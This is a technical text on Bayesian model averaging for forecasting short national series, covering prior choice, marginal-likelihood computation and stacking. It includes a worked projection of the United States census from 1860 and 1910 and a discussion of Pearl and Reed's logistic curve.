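Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery (2011), in *Default Priors and Predictive Performance in Bayesian Model Averaging, with Application*, advise analysts to use substantial prior information whenever they can readily express it as a probability distribution. Default priors are for cases where prior information is slight compared with the data. With short national series, prior information is often stronger than the data, because other countries' records can be more informative about a growth rate or ceiling than the series itself.

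Suppose 30 comparable countries grew by an average of 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A normal prior with that mean and standard deviation is reasonable for the next country. Using the standard error of the mean, about 0.18 points, would make the prior far too narrow, because it measures uncertainty about the average rather than variation among countries. The comparison countries should also have been at a similar stage of growth, since growth slows near a ceiling.

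When a ceiling has no definite upper limit, it is convenient to set a prior on the gap between the current level and the ceiling. For an index now at 120, the analyst might give the logarithm of the gap a normal distribution, with a median gap of 40 points and a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 2.5. The ceiling then has a median of 160 and a 95 percent interval from 127 to 361, and it cannot fall below the current level. If the current figure contains measurement error, the gap should be measured from the estimated true level.

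### Default priors

The *unit information prior* carries about as much information as one observation. For a parameter estimated from n observations, the prior's standard deviation is about √n standard errors, or 3.2 standard errors for ten observations. In the curvature example, that is close to the width that most favours the quadratic. Eicher and colleagues centre the prior on the best-fitting estimate, so it depends on the data. They accept the objection that this is not a true prior, but defend it as approximating the knowledge of someone who knows a little about the problem.

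This default works badly for ceilings. If ten early observations give an estimated ceiling of 160 with a standard error of 60, the unit information prior has a standard deviation of 190. It puts 42 percent of its probability below 120, a level the index has already reached, and 20 percent below zero.

For linear regression, the most common default is *Zellner's g-prior*:

β ~ N(0, g·σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹)

Here β is the vector of regression coefficients, X holds the predictors and σ² is the error variance. The matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ describes the sampling uncertainty of the least-squares estimates. The prior has the same shape as that uncertainty, and g determines how much wider it is. The prior carries as much information as n/g observations, so g = n gives a unit information prior centred on zero. Some papers, including one by Eicher and colleagues, define g as the inverse of the g used here.

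The g-prior is popular partly because it gives an exact formula. For a model with p regressors that explains a share R² of the variance, Liang and colleagues give the Bayes factor against a model with only a constant:

(1 + g)^((n−1−p)/2) / [1 + g(1 − R²)]^((n−1)/2)

Suppose a straight line explains 90 percent of the variance in ten observations and a quadratic explains 93 percent.

| g | Line against constant | Quadratic against constant | Line against quadratic |
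|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (√n) | 87 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 10 (n) | 647 | 405 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 960 | 148 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 0.16 | 201 |

When g is one million, the constant-only model receives more weight than a quadratic that explains 93 percent of the variance. Liang and colleagues call this Bartlett's paradox, which is the Jeffreys-Lindley effect for g-priors.

An analyst can also let the data determine g. The *hyper-g prior* treats g as unknown and averages over it. Its usual version has the density ½(1 + g)^(−3/2), which puts half the probability below g = 3 and leaves a long tail of large values. *Local empirical Bayes* instead estimates a separate g for each model as F − 1, or zero if that is negative, where

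F = (R²/p) / [(1 − R²)/(n − 1 − p)]

For the straight line above, F is 72 and g is 71. Choosing g this way uses the data twice, once to set the prior and once to compute the weight, and many Bayesians object to that.

Liang and colleagues also regard it as a flaw that, with a fixed g, a model's Bayes factor against the constant cannot exceed (1 + g)^((n−1−p)/2), even if the model fits perfectly. Porwal and Raftery (2022), in *Comparing methods for statistical inference with model uncertainty*, reply that this limit can be an advantage. Their example uses the heights of three fathers and their sons, recorded to the nearest inch, with each son exactly two inches taller than his father. Because the fit is perfect, the hyper-g and local empirical Bayes methods give an infinite Bayes factor in favour of a relationship. Setting g = √n gives a Bayes factor of 1.65, which is much more sensible for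 three rounded measurements. The same thing could happen with three rounded national percentages that lie on a line.

### Prior probabilities for the models

When averaging a handful of growth curves, analysts usually give every model the same prior probability. This is reasonable if the curves all differ from one another by about the same amount, but if some are near-duplicates, together they get too much prior weight.

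The levelling curve, straight line and exponential for the invented index project 147, 175 and 198 for year 30. If their marginal likelihoods and priors are equal, each has a weight of one third, and the average projection is 173. If the analyst then adds two near-copies of the levelling curve, perhaps with slightly different equations, and keeps the priors equal, each of the five candidates has a weight of one fifth. The three levelling curves together now have 60 percent of the weight, and the average projection falls to 163, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the index.

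The remedy is to divide the prior probability among families of curves first, then within each family. The three levelling curves would each receive one ninth, and the projection would return to 173. The same problem arises with error terms: if the line has three versions with different errors and the exponential has one, equal priors on each version give the line three times as much prior probability as the exponential.

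Similar problems arise in regression when predictors are highly correlated, because many models are then almost the same. In *Effect of Model Space Priors on Statistical Inference with Model Uncertainty*, Porwal and Raftery (2023) describe George's "dilution priors", which reduce the prior probability of each model in a group of similar models. They add that these priors require more computation and that publicly available software does not yet include them.

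When the candidate models use different sets of predictors, giving each model equal probability also implies a strong belief about how many predictors matter. Ten predictors allow 1,024 models, and 252 of these contain exactly five predictors. Equal probabilities therefore imply a 25 percent chance that exactly five predictors matter and only a 0.1 percent chance that none do.

A *binomial prior* includes each predictor with a chosen probability θ. A researcher who expects two of ten predictors to matter would set θ to 0.2. Setting θ to 0.5 gives the equal prior. A *beta-binomial prior* treats θ as unknown. If every value of θ is equally likely, each model size from zero to ten has a probability of 1/11, divided equally among the models of that size. The model with no predictors therefore has a prior probability of 9 percent, and each five-predictor model has 0.036 percent.

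Priors on models and priors on parameters can substitute for each other. Multiplying the prior standard deviation of an extra coefficient by c has about the same effect as dividing the prior odds of including it by c. Eicher and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why two earlier recommendations for studying economic growth gave similar results. For data with 72 countries and 41 predictors, the first recommendation used g = 41², or 1,681, and gave each predictor a one-half prior probability of inclusion. The second used g = 72 and expected seven predictors to be included. The first recommendation's prior on the coefficients is 4.8 times as wide, and expecting seven predictors instead of about 20 divides each predictor's prior odds of inclusion by the same factor.

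Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras (2012), in *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions*, propose choosing the priors on models and parameters together so that the weights depend less on prior width. In the curvature example, an analyst could do this by making the prior odds of the straight line proportional to 1/τ. The drawback is that the line would then be less probable a priori merely because the analyst was vaguer about curvature.

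### Computing the marginal likelihood

The g-prior formula is exact for a straight line or a quadratic with independent errors. It does not apply to a logistic or levelling curve, because these are not linear in their parameters.

The quickest is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC):

BIC = −2 ln(best-fit likelihood) + k ln n

Here k is the number of estimated parameters. The analyst fits each model by maximum likelihood, computes its BIC and subtracts the smallest BIC from each to keep the numbers manageable. Each model's weight is proportional to its prior model probability times exp(−BIC/2). The formula contains no parameter prior, but the approximation is most accurate for the unit information prior centred on the best-fitting estimate.

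BIC can mislead in short series. For linear regression it simplifies to n ln(1 − R²) + p ln n, apart from a constant that all models share. In the ten-observation example, this gives −20.7 for the straight line and −22.0 for the quadratic, so their weights are 0.35 and 0.65. The exact formula with g = n gives 0.61 and 0.38, with nearly all the rest on the constant model. Both calculations use a unit information prior, but the g-prior is centred on zero, so it pulls both fitted curves slightly towards a flat line. The loss of fit reduces the quadratic's advantage. The difference between the BIC and exact weights shrinks in large samples. With autocorrelated errors, the right value of n is also unclear, because ten correlated observations contain less information than ten independent ones.

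The *Laplace approximation* uses the analyst's actual priors. It replaces the product of the likelihood and the prior with a normal curve that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak:

ln p(D | M) ≈ ln p(D | θ̃, M) + ln p(θ̃ | M) + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln |H|

The first two terms are the log likelihood and log prior at the peak θ̃. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative of their sum, and |H| is its determinant. The approximation is accurate when the posterior is close to normal. The posterior of a ceiling usually has a long upper tail, so the analyst should work with the logarithm of the gap to the ceiling, which tends to be more symmetric.

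*Bridge sampling* does not require a normal posterior. Let q(θ) be the likelihood times the prior, f(θ) a density that is easy to sample from, and h(θ) a suitable weighting function. Then

p(D | M) = (average of h·q over draws from f) / (average of h·f over draws from the posterior)

The numerator estimates the integral of h·q·f. The posterior density is q divided by the marginal likelihood, so the denominator estimates the same integral divided by the marginal likelihood, and the ratio is the marginal likelihood itself. In practice, the analyst proceeds as follows:

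1. Draw several thousand parameter values from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard method of simulation.
2. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to half of the draws and use it as f.
3. Draw new values from f, and compute q and f for these and for the other half of the posterior draws.
4. Start with a guess for the marginal likelihood and use it to compute the best weighting function, 1/[s₁·q + s₂·p(D | M)·f], where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of draws from the posterior and from f.
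5. Compute the ratio, put the result back into the weighting function, and repeat until it stops changing.

Some programs drop constants from the likelihood or the prior to save time. This is harmless for estimation, but bridge sampling needs every constant.

The *harmonic mean estimator*, which averages 1/likelihood over draws from the posterior and takes the inverse, is much easier to compute. The identity behind it is correct, but the estimate is unsafe. In the curvature example, prior standard deviations of 100 and 1,000 give almost the same posterior draws and so almost the same estimate, although the true marginal likelihoods differ by a factor of ten. The difference comes from parameter values so far from the data that a simulation of practical length never draws them. If such a value does occur, it can dominate the average. In this example, the variance of the average is infinite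 whenever the prior is wider than the likelihood, so a longer run does not reliably fix the problem.

For three nonlinear curves and ten data points, bridge sampling with proper priors is the best choice. The models are small enough to check its results directly, either by averaging the likelihood over a million draws from the prior or by summing the likelihood times the prior over a grid. If the posterior is a tenth as wide as the prior for each of four parameters, about 100 of the million draws land where the likelihood is substantial, and the error is around 10 percent. A grid with 200 values for each of three parameters needs eight million evaluations, which a laptop can do quickly. The Laplace approximation is a useful third check, and BIC is better suited to a first look.

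### When there are too many models to list

Each model is easy to evaluate, but with many possible predictors there are too many models to evaluate them all in practice. Porwal and Raftery put the practical limit at 25 or 30 predictors. The growth data have 41, which give about two trillion models.

In their study of test scores, Kaplan and colleagues used a *birth-death* algorithm, which moves from model to model and concentrates on the probable ones. At each step, it proposes adding a randomly chosen predictor (a birth) or removing one (a death). It then compares the posterior probabilities of the proposed and current models, adjusted for how likely each move was to be proposed. Without that adjustment, it would always accept a more probable model and accept one half as probable half the time. In a long run, the share of steps spent at each model approaches its posterior probability. The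 sum in the denominator of the weights cancels from the comparison, so the algorithm never has to compute it.

A search can still miss important models. Eicher and colleagues tried three algorithms on the growth data. MCMC and a method that searches systematically for the best subsets of predictors gave very similar results. The third, which chose predictors by a process like flipping coins, took much longer and missed the most probable models. Running the algorithm from several starting points is a simple check for missed models. With only a few growth curves, no search is necessary because the analyst can compute every weight directly.

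### What comparisons of default priors found

Eicher and colleagues tested 12 parameter priors on the growth data. With equal model priors, between 7 and 22 predictors had more than a 50 percent probability of belonging in the model, depending on the parameter prior. The probability for one predictor, former Spanish colony status, ranged from about zero to 95 percent.

They then split the data at random 400 times, fitting to 80 percent of the countries and predicting the rest. The unit information prior with equal model priors had the lowest squared errors. It also did best on the continuous ranked probability score, which assesses the whole predictive distribution but penalizes extreme errors less than the log score does. Four other priors did better on the log score, but they discount this result because of outliers in the data. The unit information prior's advantage over some alternatives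 was also small. It beat g = √n in only 53 percent of splits on the ranked probability score and in 38 percent on the log score.

Later comparisons produced a different ranking. Porwal and Raftery compared 21 methods, including some that do not average over models. For each of 14 real datasets, they selected a regression model and simulated 100 new sets of outcomes from it. They scored each method on its parameter estimates and predictions, the intervals for both, and how well it identified the right predictors. BMA with g = √n, the hyper-g prior and local empirical Bayes did best overall. The unit information prior ranked lower, and g = 1 came near the bottom. For the three best priors, averaging also beat choosing the single most probable model on every measure of accuracy. Porwal and Raftery suggest that their wider range of realistic simulations may explain why their results differ from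 those of Eicher and colleagues.

In their 2023 study, Porwal and Raftery combined those three parameter priors with eight model priors on the same datasets. The beta-binomial prior that gives every model size the same probability did best with each parameter prior. With g = √n, equal probabilities for all models gave an average error score 20 percent worse. Complexity priors, which strongly favour small models, were 30 to 79 percent worse. A binomial prior with an expected model size of seven predictors was only 5 percent worse. It did better than equal probabilities, the opposite of what Eicher and colleagues had found.

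Sekulovski, Bartoš and colleagues (2025) compared 28 methods for predicting outcomes with two possible values, such as whether a country reaches a target. Their preregistered study, *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression*, used simulations based on 11 datasets. The best method was BMA with g set to the larger of n and p², where p is the number of candidate predictors. BIC came second and g = √n sixth, but the differences were only a few percent.

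The ranking changed completely in datasets where some combination of predictors perfectly separated the two outcomes, which is common in small samples. In these datasets, the top-ranked prior from the other datasets had 33 times the coefficient error of the reference method. Methods that shrink coefficients without averaging over models did best, and local empirical Bayes was the most reliable prior across both kinds of dataset.

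The best value of g has therefore differed from study to study. Raftery co-authored all four studies, and their simulations draw the data from one of the candidate models, a case where BMA should do well. The smallest dataset in the two studies by Porwal and Raftery has 40 observations, and none of the four studies compares growth curves. For a series of ten observations, the studies provide better evidence against extreme priors than for any particular default, so an analyst should compute the weights under several reasonable priors.

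The choice of prior can change the model weights without changing the forecast much. Kaplan and colleagues tried four choices of g with three model priors and found virtually no difference in predictive performance. Different sets of predictors can give similar forecasts, so moving weight between them may have little effect. But growth curves diverge over a long horizon, so a prior that moves weight between them also changes the projection.

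## A worked example with the United States census

The United States census provides a long series of population counts with known outcomes, so it can both illustrate and test the whole calculation. The example projects from 1910, when thirteen censuses were available, to 1950 and 2020, then repeats the exercise from 1860, when only eight were available.

### The data and the three candidates

The counts come from *Population and Area* (US Census Bureau, 2008). The models predict g, the natural logarithm of the ratio of each count to the previous one. A g of 0.30 means a rise of 35 percent in a decade.

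| Census | Population (millions) | g over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3.929 | 0.301 |
| 1800 | 5.308 | 0.310 |
| 1810 | 7.240 | 0.286 |
| 1820 | 9.638 | 0.289 |
| 1830 | 12.866 | 0.283 |
| 1840 | 17.069 | 0.307 |
| 1850 | 23.192 | 0.304 |
| 1860 | 31.443 | 0.204 |
| 1870 | 38.558 | 0.264 |
| 1880 | 50.189 | 0.227 |
| 1890 | 62.980 | 0.191 |
| 1900 | 76.212 | 0.191 |
| 1910 | 92.228 | |

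Growth stayed near 0.30 until 1860 and then fell by about a third. Census day moved from August to June in 1830 and from June to April in 1910, so the intervals ending in those years are about two months short. This lowers their growth figures by 1 or 2 percent, and the figures here are not adjusted for it.

Each candidate relates g to P, the population in millions at the start of the decade:

- In the exponential model, g is constant.
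- In the logistic-type model, g changes in a straight line with P.
- In the Gompertz model, g changes in a straight line with ln P.

In the second form, percentage growth falls in a straight line as the population rises, as it does in the logistic curve. The statistician Udny Yule called this the curve's "fundamental property" in 1925, in a passage reprinted in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997). The form is called "logistic type" here because a model with ten-year steps only approximates the continuous curve. *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve* (Pflaumer, 2012) derives the third form, in which growth is proportional to the gap between the logarithm of the ceiling and the logarithm of the population.

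All three models have independent, normally distributed errors in g. These errors accumulate in the level, so the exponential model is a random walk with drift for log population. The three models predict the same twelve numbers on the same scale, so their likelihoods need no correction for the logarithm.

### Fitting and weighting the models in 1910

Least squares gives the equations below. The residual sum of squares (RSS) is the sum of the squared differences between actual and fitted growth. Apart from a shared constant, BIC is n ln(RSS/n) plus a penalty of ln n for each slope, which is about 2.5 when n = 12. Each model has a prior probability of one third.

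| Model | Fitted equation | RSS | n ln(RSS/n) | BIC | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | g = 0.263 | 0.02409 | −74.5 | −74.5 | 0.0004 |
| Logistic type | g = 0.3112 − 0.001707·P | 0.00545 | −92.4 | −89.9 | 0.914 |
| Gompertz | g = 0.3765 − 0.03856·ln P | 0.00808 | −87.6 | −85.2 | 0.086 |

The exponential's BIC is about 15 higher than the logistic-type model's, so its weight relative to that model is about exp(−7.7), or 0.0005. The logistic-type and Gompertz models both have a slope, so BIC penalizes them equally and they differ only in fit. The logistic-type model fits better mainly because growth was so steady before 1860, as it is in a logistic far below its ceiling. In the Gompertz model, growth falls by the same amount every time the population doubles, so the fitted equation gives 0.255 for the 1850s, when actual growth was 0.304.

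Setting g to zero gives the logistic-type model a ceiling of 0.3112/0.001707, or about 182 million. Uncertainty in the slope alone gives this ceiling a 95 percent interval of roughly 140 to 277 million.

The Gompertz ceiling is exp(0.3765/0.03856) million, or about 17 billion. That would be about 4,900 people per square mile of land, compared with 26 in 1910. Yet the model explains two thirds of the variance in growth, and its slope is more than four standard errors from zero. The data establish that growth was slowing, but the ceiling is so far beyond the observed populations that a small change in the slope changes it greatly. The same kind of 95 percent interval for the ceiling runs from 1.8 billion to about 16 trillion.

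The fitting method matters nearly as much. Pflaumer fitted a Gompertz curve to the population counts for the same years, rather than to the growth rates, and obtained a ceiling of 1.9 billion. Such an absurdly high ceiling makes the curve useless for estimating where growth will end, but it need not make a projection for 1950 inaccurate, because the population would still be a small fraction of the ceiling by then.

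### Projections for 1950 and 2020

To project a model without noise, the analyst computes g from the current population, multiplies the population by e^g, and repeats. In 1910 the logistic-type equation gives g = 0.3112 − 0.001707 × 92.2, or 0.154. The projection for 1920 is therefore 92.2 × e^0.154, or 107.6 million. Putting that figure back into the equation gives growth for the 1920s. The projection reaches 1950 after four steps and 2020 after eleven. All figures in the table are in millions.

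| Year | Exponential | Logistic type | Gompertz | BMA mean | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 156 | 122 | 137 | 123 | 123 |
| 1940 | 203 | 135 | 165 | 138 | 132 |
| 1950 | 264 | 147 | 198 | 151 | 151 |
| 1960 | 344 | 156 | 235 | 163 | 179 |
| 2020 | 1,664 | 179 | 580 | 214 | 331 |

For 1950 the weighted mean is 0.0004 × 264 + 0.914 × 147 + 0.086 × 198, or about 151 million. The census counted 151.3 million. This is very close for a forecast made forty years ahead from three simple curves, but it is partly luck. The weighted mean is 6 million too high for 1940 and 17 million too low for 1960. The population grew by only 7.3 percent in the 1930s, the decade of the Depression, which left it below the projection, and then by 14.5 percent in the 1940s, which brought it back.

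No curve fitted in 1910 contained information about either event. In *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, Davis (1960) attributes the second to more marriage, earlier marriage and higher birth rates, and calls the resulting growth "wholly unexpected". Births stayed high in the 1950s, and the population grew by another 18.5 percent.

The between-model standard deviation is about 14 million in 1950 and 117 million in 2020. A complete forecast must also include the within-model variance. A linear approximation around each fitted path gives a within-model standard deviation for 1950 of about 13 million under the logistic-type model and 17 million under the Gompertz. Combining the within-model and between-model variances gives the mixture a standard deviation of about 20 million in 1950.

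By 2020, disagreement between the models accounts for more than four fifths of the total variance. The BMA mean, at 214 million, is 117 million below the 2020 census count of 331.4 million. It lies between the two main forecasts, 179 and 580 million.

The intervals show the benefit of averaging more clearly than the mean does. Under the logistic-type model alone, the 95 percent interval for 2020 is roughly 135 to 265 million, which excludes the actual count. The mixture's interval is roughly 135 to 660 million, which includes it. Almost all the additional width comes from the Gompertz model, even though its weight is only 0.086. The mixture gives about a 9 percent chance of a population of 331 million or more. Discarding every model with a weight below 10 percent would have removed this part of the forecast.

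### Sensitivity to the prior

The g-prior formula is a useful check on the BIC weights. Its g is the prior width, not the growth rate. The logistic-type model explains 77 percent of the variance in growth and the Gompertz model 66 percent. With n = 12 and one slope, the formula gives these weights:

| Prior width g | Exponential | Logistic type | Gompertz | BMA mean for 2020 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
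| 3.5 (√n) | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 296 |
| 12 (n) | 0.003 | 0.838 | 0.159 | 247 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 232 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 512 |

The means use the least-squares curves throughout, so only the weights change. A full calculation with g = 12 would also shrink each slope by one thirteenth, raising the logistic-type ceiling from 182 million to about 195 million.

With g at one million, the exponential model gets a fifth of the weight even though its RSS is more than four times that of the logistic-type model. Its projection of 1,664 million then contributes about two thirds of the mean of 512 million. This prior is easy to reject because it gives the logistic-type slope a standard deviation of 0.29. Under it, an increase of one million people could plausibly change growth by 0.29, about as much as the population grew in an entire decade before 1860. With g = 12 the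 standard deviation is 0.001, a sensible size for a slope estimated at −0.0017.

Even without the extreme prior, the projection depends on how the models are weighted. Three defensible choices, a prior width of √n, a prior width of n, and BIC, give means of 296, 247 and 214 million for 2020. The logistic-type model has the largest weight under all three, but its lead over the Gompertz varies. Their forecasts are 400 million apart, so moving 10 percentage points of weight from one to the other shifts the mean by 40 million. The 1950 forecast varies less, from 151 million under BIC to 155 million with g = 12 and 161 million with √n, but its near-perfect agreement with the census also depended on the choice of weights.

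### Sensitivity to one census count

The count for 1870 is doubtful. *Population and Area* gives 39.8 million as the main figure, adjusted for people the census missed in the southern states, and puts the unrevised count of 38.6 million in a footnote. The example uses the unrevised count. An analyst in 1910 could have used either, since *Population Growth, Distribution, and Congressional Apportionment* traces the estimate of the undercount to the report of the 1890 census, published in 1895.

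The revision changes one of the thirteen counts by 3 percent. It raises growth in the 1860s from 0.204 to 0.236 and lowers growth in the 1870s from 0.264 to 0.231, so the slowdown becomes much smoother. The RSS of the logistic-type model falls by almost half, and the BIC weights become 0.00001, 0.986 and 0.014. The BMA mean falls from 151 to 146 million for 1950 and from 214 to 182 million for 2020.

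The revised count therefore makes the analyst more confident in a ceiling that the population passed about fifty years later. The revision is also not fully independent of the growth models. Census officials had no second count of the South, and according to *Population Growth, Distribution, and Congressional Apportionment*, they based the correction on "rather simplistic assumptions" about growth rates from 1860 to 1890. A figure derived by assuming regular growth will favour a smooth curve. It is better for the data model to give the 1870 count its own measurement error, large enough to cover both figures.

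### The same calculation in 1860

An analyst in 1860 had eight counts and seven growth rates, all between 0.283 and 0.310. The exponential model fits these rates with an RSS of 0.00073, and adding a slope barely reduces the RSS. The BIC weights are 0.56 for the exponential model, 0.23 for the logistic-type model and 0.21 for the Gompertz model.

These weights provide almost no evidence about the shape of the curve. If all three models had fitted equally well, the penalty for a slope alone would have produced weights of 0.57, 0.215 and 0.215. The exponential model has the largest weight because it is simpler, and the data favor neither it nor the alternatives.

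The fitted slopes are just as uninformative. In the logistic-type model the slope is positive, so growth speeds up as the population rises and there is no ceiling. In the address that Shulman reprints, Yule warned that a population whose percentage growth rises steadily cannot be following a simple logistic. In the Gompertz model the slope is negative but so close to zero that the ceiling has about 600 digits.

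For 1910, fifty years ahead, the exponential and the Gompertz both project 139 million and the logistic-type model projects 148 million. The BMA mean is 141 million, with a between-model standard deviation of only 4 million. The actual count was 92 million. Growth averaged 0.215 a decade over those fifty years, compared with 0.297 before.

The exponential's 95 percent interval is also far too narrow. With σ = 0.011, the formula for a random walk with drift gives log population in 1910 a standard error of √(5 × 0.011² × 12/7), or 0.032, and an interval of about 128 to 150 million. The actual count lies almost 13 standard errors below the central forecast. The estimate of σ is small because growth was steady for seven decades, and the model assumes that future decades will be equally steady.

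The logistic-type model allows for a slowdown because its slope is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0016 to +0.0021. At the lower end, the ceiling is about 200 million, close to the estimates analysts obtained fifty years later, and the projection for 1910 is 99 million. The slowdown that occurred was thus just inside the range this model allowed, but the mixture gave a probability of less than 1 percent to a 1910 population of 92 million or less.

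Better weights could not have fixed this, because all three central projections were far too high. An informative prior could have helped. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who introduced the logistic curve, used the American counts up to 1840 as his example of unrestricted growth. In an 1845 memoir, translated by Shulman, he wrote that such growth occurs only in exceptional circumstances, such as when an advanced people settles a vast and fertile territory. He expected growth to slow once good land became hard to find. That reasoning supports a prior centred on a negative slope, but it does not support any particular ceiling.

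Others had already projected American growth without a slowdown. Pflaumer describes a 1775 forecast by Edward Wigglesworth, a Harvard professor who observed that the population was doubling every 25 years. Extending that rate to 1975 gives 640 million people, about three times the actual population.

### Pearl and Reed's logistic projection

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and his colleague Lowell Reed published a logistic curve for the American population, fitted to the censuses from 1790 to 1910. They derived it for growth in an area with a limited capacity to support people. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the curve in its final form, in millions, with t in years from 1780:

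y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32·e^(−0.0313t))

Pearl and Reed's ceiling is 197 million, compared with 182 million in the worked example. Both estimates come from a logistic curve and the same years of data, but Pearl and Reed's curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, while the worked example uses the growth in all twelve decades. Pearl and Reed also counted only the continental United States, which makes a difference of about 0.3 million in 1910.

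At first the curve forecast very well. It was 1.6 percent too high in 1920, 0.3 percent too low in 1930 and 3.7 percent too high in 1940. Pearl and colleagues could not tell whether the last error was a temporary fluctuation or the start of a new trend. They fitted a second logistic to all the counts up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million.

| Year | First curve, data to 1910 (millions) | Second curve, data to 1940 (millions) | Census count (millions) |
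|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.3 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

Adding thirty years of data made the forecasts worse, because the low growth of the 1930s lowered the estimated ceiling just before births surged. The population had passed the refitted ceiling by July 1962 and the original one by July 1967. In 1960, Davis had already called the future course of the original curve "wholly unbelievable".

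Pearl and Reed said that a population would continue along the same logistic only if no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" occurred in the conditions of its growth, and they promised a new curve if one did. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the ceiling hard to use for planning, since nobody in 1920 could know whether the condition would hold. The earlier data did not meet it very well either. According to *Population and Area*, the country's land area quadrupled between 1790 and 1870, so a curve meant to describe growth in a limited area was fitted to data from a period when the area was expanding.

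Pflaumer repeated the fits with later data. A logistic curve fitted to the censuses from 1790 to 2010 has a ceiling of 485 million, two and a half times Pearl and Reed's. The Gompertz ceiling fell from 12 billion with data through 1890 to 411 million with data through 1950, then rose to 1.4 billion with data through 2010. The conventional standard error of any one of these ceilings is a poor guide to how much the next few censuses would change the estimate.

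James Stevens, a physicist at the University of Maine, made an early projection that did much better over the long run. He fitted a quadratic to the counts from 1790 to 1880 and projected 287.8 million for 2000, only 2 percent above the actual count. In a quadratic of this kind, the population grows by more each year and has no ceiling, but its percentage growth gradually declines. None of the three models in the worked example behaves like this within a century of 1910, because the logistic model levels off too early and the other two grow too fast. Pflaumer identified Stevens's success after the fact, among several old forecasts, so it is weak evidence that an analyst in 1910 should have preferred a quadratic, though it better supports including one among the candidate models.

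## Weights based on forecasting performance

The BMA weights in the census example are probabilities only if one of the three simple equations generated the growth of the American population, which few analysts would believe. The alternative is to choose weights that would have made the mixture forecast well in the past. This method does not assume that any of the equations is true, but it requires past forecasts, and a short national series provides very few.

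### When no candidate is true

In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguish three settings, which statisticians label by the set of candidates, M. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define them as follows:

- **M-closed:** the true model is one of the candidates, but the analyst does not know which.
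- **M-complete:** the true model exists outside the set, and the analyst uses the candidates because they are easier to compute or explain.
- **M-open:** the true model is outside the set, and the analyst cannot write it down.

A simulation from a known curve is M-closed. A demographer who believes a detailed model of births, deaths and migration but projects with a simple curve is in the M-complete setting. Most national series are M-open, because nobody can write down the process behind wars, recessions and policy changes. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that the boundary between M-complete and M-open is not fixed. For example, *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) drops the idea of a true model in the M-complete setting and uses a reference model instead.

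In the M-closed setting, a posterior model probability is the probability that the model generated the data. Outside that setting, the literal probability of every candidate is zero, and *Discrimination for Two Way Models with Insurance Application* (2010) concludes that even prior probabilities on the candidates make no sense. The formula still produces weights that add to one. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, interprets each weight more loosely as the probability that a model is the most useful of the set. He warns that if all the candidates are poor, a weight near one means only that a model is "less useless than the rest". Clyde and Iversen (2013), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, treat the models as actions to choose among rather than possible states of the world, so the weights are part of a decision and need no interpretation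 as probabilities.

### Why BMA converges on one candidate

A model's *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the average log score it loses per observation compared with the true process. If two candidates have divergences d₁ and d₂, the Bayes factor in favour of candidate 1 grows roughly as exp[n(d₂ − d₁)], where n is the number of observations. If d₂ − d₁ is 0.1, the factor is about 2.7 after 10 observations and 22,000 after 100. With enough data, the candidate with the smallest divergence receives nearly all the weight, even if its divergence is large.

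Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means of 1 through 8. BMA converges on the candidate with mean 3 because it has the smallest divergence from the true distribution, 0.08 per observation, compared with 0.18 for the candidate with mean 4. A mixture with 62 percent of the weight on mean 3 and 38 percent on mean 4 has a divergence of only 0.011. Stacking searches for such a mixture, and in their simulations it scored higher than BMA except in extremely small samples.

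The loss from using BMA instead of the best mixture can be much larger. In *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, Geweke and Amisano describe a case with two models. The clearly better model assigns a probability below 0.001 to a range of outcomes that occurs about 5 percent of the time, while the worse model covers that range. For 100 observations, the better model has an expected log score of −269.1, and BMA gives the worse model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The best mixture gives the worse model a weight of 9 percent and has an expected log score of −230.3, close to the true process's −225.3.

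### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights by scoring the mixture itself:

1. Leave out an observation yᵢ, fit each model without it, and record the density pᵢₖ that model k gives to the value that occurred.
2. Repeat for the other held-out observations.
3. Find the weights that maximise Σᵢ ln(Σₖ wₖ·pᵢₖ), with no weight below zero and a total of one.
4. Refit every model to the whole series and mix their forecasts with these weights.

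The optimisation is easy because any local maximum of the summed score is also the global maximum. For two models, an analyst can try every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

Suppose a straight line and a curve that levels off each forecast five held-out values of an index. The line forecasts more accurately in four of the five years but does badly in the other.

| Held-out year | Line | Levelling curve | Mixture, 0.8 and 0.2 |
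|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four good years | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.176 |
| The bad year | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.044 |
| Summed log score | −10.35 | −12.07 | −10.07 |

The best weight for the line is exactly 0.8. The levelling curve gets the other 20 percent because of the single year when the line fails, although the curve's total score is much lower. This dependence on one year also makes the weights fragile. If the line also failed in one of the good years, its weight would be 0.43, and if it never failed, its weight would be 1.

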